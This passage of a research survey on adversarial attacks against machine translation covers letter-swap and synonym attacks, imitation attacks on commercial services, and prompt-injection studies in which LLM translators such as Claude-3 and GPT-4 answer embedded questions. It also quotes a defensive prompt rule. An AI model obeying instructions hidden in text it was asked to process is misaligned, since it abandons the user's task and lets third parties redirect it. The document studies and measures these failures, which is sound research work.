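The first attack damages the translation most, but it damages the source just as much. Letter swaps were the only method with an average above 1 for every language and model tested. Part of that lead comes from the metric, because a swap leaves most character sequences intact while a synonym may share none. With METEOR, which recognises synonyms, substituting similar words preserved the source better than letter swaps did in Czech and German.

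The choice of edits also affected adversarial training. When the model trained only on sentences with unrestricted replacements, its chrF score on ordinary French text fell from 55.7 to 53.4, and letter swaps did slightly more damage than before. Each altered sentence kept its old translation, so the model was partly learning to translate "building" as "why". Training only on letter swaps left the score on ordinary text at 55.6 and reduced the loss from letter swaps from 23.6% to 15.7%.

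### Altering both sides of the translator

A translation model writes one word at a time, predicting each from the source and the words so far. In ordinary training, those earlier words come from a correct reference translation, but in use the model produces them itself, so an early mistake caused by a damaged source can lead to others. *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs* (Cheng, Jiang and Macherey, 2019) addressed this by altering both the source and the earlier words during training.

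1. **Alter the source.** The program picks a quarter of the source words at random. For each, a language model suggests ten words that would fit the context, and the program takes the one whose vector differs from the original's in the direction that most raises the loss.
2. **Alter the earlier words.** It does the same to half of the words the model receives as its translation so far. It prefers positions that the model links most strongly to the changed source words.
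3. **Keep the answer.** The model must still predict the original reference translation, y. With x′ and z′ for the two altered inputs, the added loss is −log P(y | x′, z′).

The researchers trained on this loss together with the ordinary one. Generating the altered text made training at most 20% slower.

On clean text, the method raised average BLEU for Chinese to English by 2.25 points. For English to German, it raised the score of the larger of two transformers from 28.40 to 30.01. To test robustness, Cheng and colleagues took the Chinese validation set they had also used to tune the method and replaced some of its words with words that have similar vectors. They made 100 versions of each sentence and used a language model to pick the most natural one.

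| Words replaced | Ordinary transformer | Trained on altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.59 | 46.95 |
| 5% | 41.54 | 44.20 |
| 10% | 38.84 | 41.71 |
| 15% | 35.71 | 39.89 |

The retrained model's advantage grew from 2.4 points on clean text to 4.2 on noisy text, so more than half of it was already there without the noise. The retrained model did lose less as the noise increased, 7.1 points compared with 8.9.

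Most of the gain came from altering the earlier words of the translation. Training with the extra language models alone scored 45.08 on the clean validation set. Altering only the source raised this to 45.23, altering only the earlier words of the translation raised it to 46.26, and altering both raised it to 46.95. The model seems to have benefited mainly from practice at continuing correctly after a wrong word.

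The criterion of Michel and colleagues casts doubt on the noisy scores. The test kept the old reference translation, even though words with similar vectors can have opposite meanings, as "domestic" and "foreign" do. A model would therefore score higher by ignoring a changed word than by translating it accurately. In the example that opens Cheng and colleagues' paper, the edit changes "he" to "she". The ordinary model translated the edited sentence badly, but a correct translation would also have differed from the original translation. Without a check by human readers, one cannot tell how much of the improvement is robustness and how much is overstability.

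### Errors found on a copy

Companies do not publish the parameters of their translation services, so an attacker cannot compute gradients for them. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, tested whether an attacker could use a copy instead. They collected translations from Google, Bing and Systran and trained their own models to reproduce them. The table gives BLEU for English to German on news, which resembled the collected sentences, and on TED talks, which did not.

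| Service | News, original | News, copy | TED talks, original | TED talks, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 31.1 |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 32.0 | 31.4 |

A copy of Google's Nepali-to-English system came even closer, scoring 22.0 to the original's 22.1. In an experiment with local models, a copy could agree with its original more closely than two models trained on the same data from different random seeds agreed with each other.

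They then searched the copies for errors and tried the results on the real services. One kind of attack aimed to turn a word of the translation into its opposite by changing about a tenth of the source. Against the copies, it worked on 77% to 88% of sentences. Of these successes, 22% also worked on Google, 12% on Bing and 23% on Systran. In one hand-picked case, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in a plea for help made Google give the temperature as 22°C, although 102°F is about 39°C.

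Another attack produced nonsense meant to be translated as a threat or an insult, and between 11% and 17.5% of these examples transferred. Nonsense has no correct translation, so these cases are weak evidence about accuracy, but a company would still not want its service to output a bomb threat. Examples made with an ordinary model trained on public data transferred to Google 8.8% of the time, about half as often as those made with the copy. Most of the copy's errors therefore did not transfer, but copying still helped the attacker.

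Phrases that work on any sentence also transferred. Adding one phrase changed Systran's translations so much that they scored 5.46 BLEU against its own earlier output, compared with about 60 after random additions of the same length. Another phrase made Bing leave out everything after it in 76 of 100 cases. The researchers ran these tests in April 2020 and reported the problems to all three companies.

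The proposed defence makes the service's translations less useful for training a copy. For each sentence, the service generates 100 alternative translations and discards those too different from its original translation. From the rest, it returns the one whose gradient would move a copying model in the direction most different from that of the original translation's gradient. In one setting, this lowered the service's BLEU from 34.6 to 33.8 and the copy's from 34.5 to 32.7. The strongest setting reduced the transfer rate of nonsense attacks from 38% to 27%.

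That benefit is modest, given that every user gets a slightly worse translation and the service has to produce and evaluate 100 candidates for each sentence. No defence of this type could eliminate transfer, either. When Wallace and colleagues trained two models on separate halves of a dataset, 11.5% of attacks on one still worked on the other.

### Translators that answer the text

An LLM asked to translate a question can answer it instead, which a system built only for translation cannot do. Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, tested this with 817 factual questions, adding a sentence that told the model to answer instead of translating.

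BLEU is a poor measure of this failure. For a question about which movies Australia still bans for being offensive, a good translation scored 23 because it used "films" and "offensiveness" where the reference used other words. An answer stating that no movies are banned there scored 39 because it repeated more of the reference's words. The researchers therefore counted the outputs that ended in a question mark, but this wrongly credited some untuned Llama 2 models that just repeated the English question.

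In some of the older GPT-3 models, the attack succeeded more often against the larger versions than the middle-sized ones when translating into German or French. Two later models of the largest size reversed this trend, and a single worked example in the prompt prevented it in Llama 2. Even without the added sentence, all the models were more likely to answer questions written in English than questions in other languages. Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that text in the language a model knows best is more distracting.

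### The WMT 2024 test suite

In *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) extended their earlier test to the systems in the 2024 round of WMT, an annual translation competition. They used the questions in six forms. The first is unaltered, and the second begins with a direct instruction not to translate. The next two imitate a finished translation followed by a new task, one with an example question and answer and one without. The last two put the same material in JSON, a data format.

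They checked each output in several ways:

- whether it ends in a question mark
- whether it is closer to the reference translation or to a list of possible answers, by BLEU and by a version of chrF
- whether it is in the right language
- whether a small GPT-4o model judges it to be a translation, an answer or something else

By the last measure, averaged over all language pairs, general LLMs answered 46% of the questions after the direct instruction, LLMs adapted for translation answered 26%, and commercial online services answered 14%. When the questions came without an instruction, the judge classified 6% or 7% of each group's outputs as answers. Individual systems differed far more than these group averages. The table shows the shares of outputs that the judge classified as translations and as answers for five of the general LLMs.

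| System | English to Russian: translated | English to Russian: answered | English to German: translated | English to German: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 2.4% | 97.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 12.7% | 87.3% | 85.6% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4 | 21.5% | 78.5% | 79.9% | 20.1% |
| CommandR-plus | 58.6% | 35.4% | 49.2% | 44.8% |
| Aya23 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 97.9% | 1.5% |

Claude-3 could do the task, since its Russian translations of the unaltered questions had the highest BLEU score of any system. But it followed the instruction in the text nearly every time, almost always without writing any Russian. The four online services answered between 10% and 22% of the Russian items, and the LLMs adapted for translation answered between 6% and 54%.

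The differences between Russian and German are suspiciously large, and the judge may be part of the reason. In the Russian test, 67% of GPT-4's outputs ended in a question mark, but the judge classified only 21.5% as translations. The problem is worse when the input includes a worked example. All of GPT-4's Russian outputs for these inputs were closer to the reference translation than to the answers, yet the judge classified none as translations and 78% as answers. A faithful translation of such an input contains the answer to the example question, which probably caused the misclassifications. The results for the direct instruction are easier to trust, especially for Claude-3, where all the measures agree.

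These are failures for a translation service even if the text says not to translate it, because users want to know what the text says, including any instructions in it. The WMT organisers had also shown the general LLMs four worked examples of translation. A human translator given the same material would translate the instruction along with the question.

The weakness also appeared outside competitions. In February 2026, Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* reported that Google Translate's new Advanced mode sometimes obeyed instructions in the text, while its Classic mode did not. A LessWrong post from the same month, *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model*, describes entering a question in Chinese followed by a note in English asking for the answer. The service answered some questions instead of translating them, giving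 "(Paris)" for the capital of France, and it answered one question about half the time. Several commenters could not reproduce the behaviour, perhaps because Google was serving different models to different users.

Some researchers now word their translation prompts to guard against instructions embedded in the source text. The prompt used to translate test material for *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tells the model to treat the source strictly as plain text and not to follow any instructions in it.

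### Stray notes and larger models

Text can contain instructions without anyone intending an attack. A draft may include an editor's note to revise a paragraph, or a copied web page may include the words "Output as JSON". *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistractionIF, a benchmark built from such stray instructions. Each item has a main task, such as translating, polishing or extracting information, and a marked block of text containing three stray instructions. The model passes only if it does the task, ignores all three and keeps the right format. GPT-4o judged the outputs, and the researchers checked 200 of its judgements for each of several models.

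In the Qwen3 family, with reasoning switched off, the pass rate fell from 66.0% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 37.6% for the largest (235 billion). The larger models tended to treat the block as a structured document in which some lines were content and others were requests. Reasoning made the family's conventional models, of up to 32 billion parameters, more likely to follow the notes, but it helped the three mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. None of the leading commercial models in the study, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, was fully reliable. The pass rates combine all the tasks, so the trend for translation alone could differ.

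Su and colleagues looked for the cause in the probabilities that models assign to good and bad responses. They took 131 responses in which the largest Qwen3 model had failed completely and divided their perplexity by that of correct responses. A high ratio means that a model assigns much lower probability to the bad responses than to the correct ones. The ratio fell from 2.24 for the smallest model to 1.30 for the 32-billion-parameter version, which the researchers interpret as a loss of ability to tell the two apart. But the bad responses all came from the largest model in the same family, so the models closest to it in size may assign them higher probability simply because they generate similar text.

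Reinforcement learning partly fixed the weakness. After Qwen3-8B was trained on 2,000 new items, with a reward for each criterion met, its pass rate rose from 54.0% to 66.0% when the task and the text were in one message, and from 60.0% to 75.5% when the task was in the system prompt. Its general ability to follow instructions did not decline. The perplexity ratio rose only from 1.45 to 1.51, so it seems to account for little of the improvement. The training and test items came from the same generator and used the same 40 or so kinds of note, so it is unclear how the model would handle other kinds.
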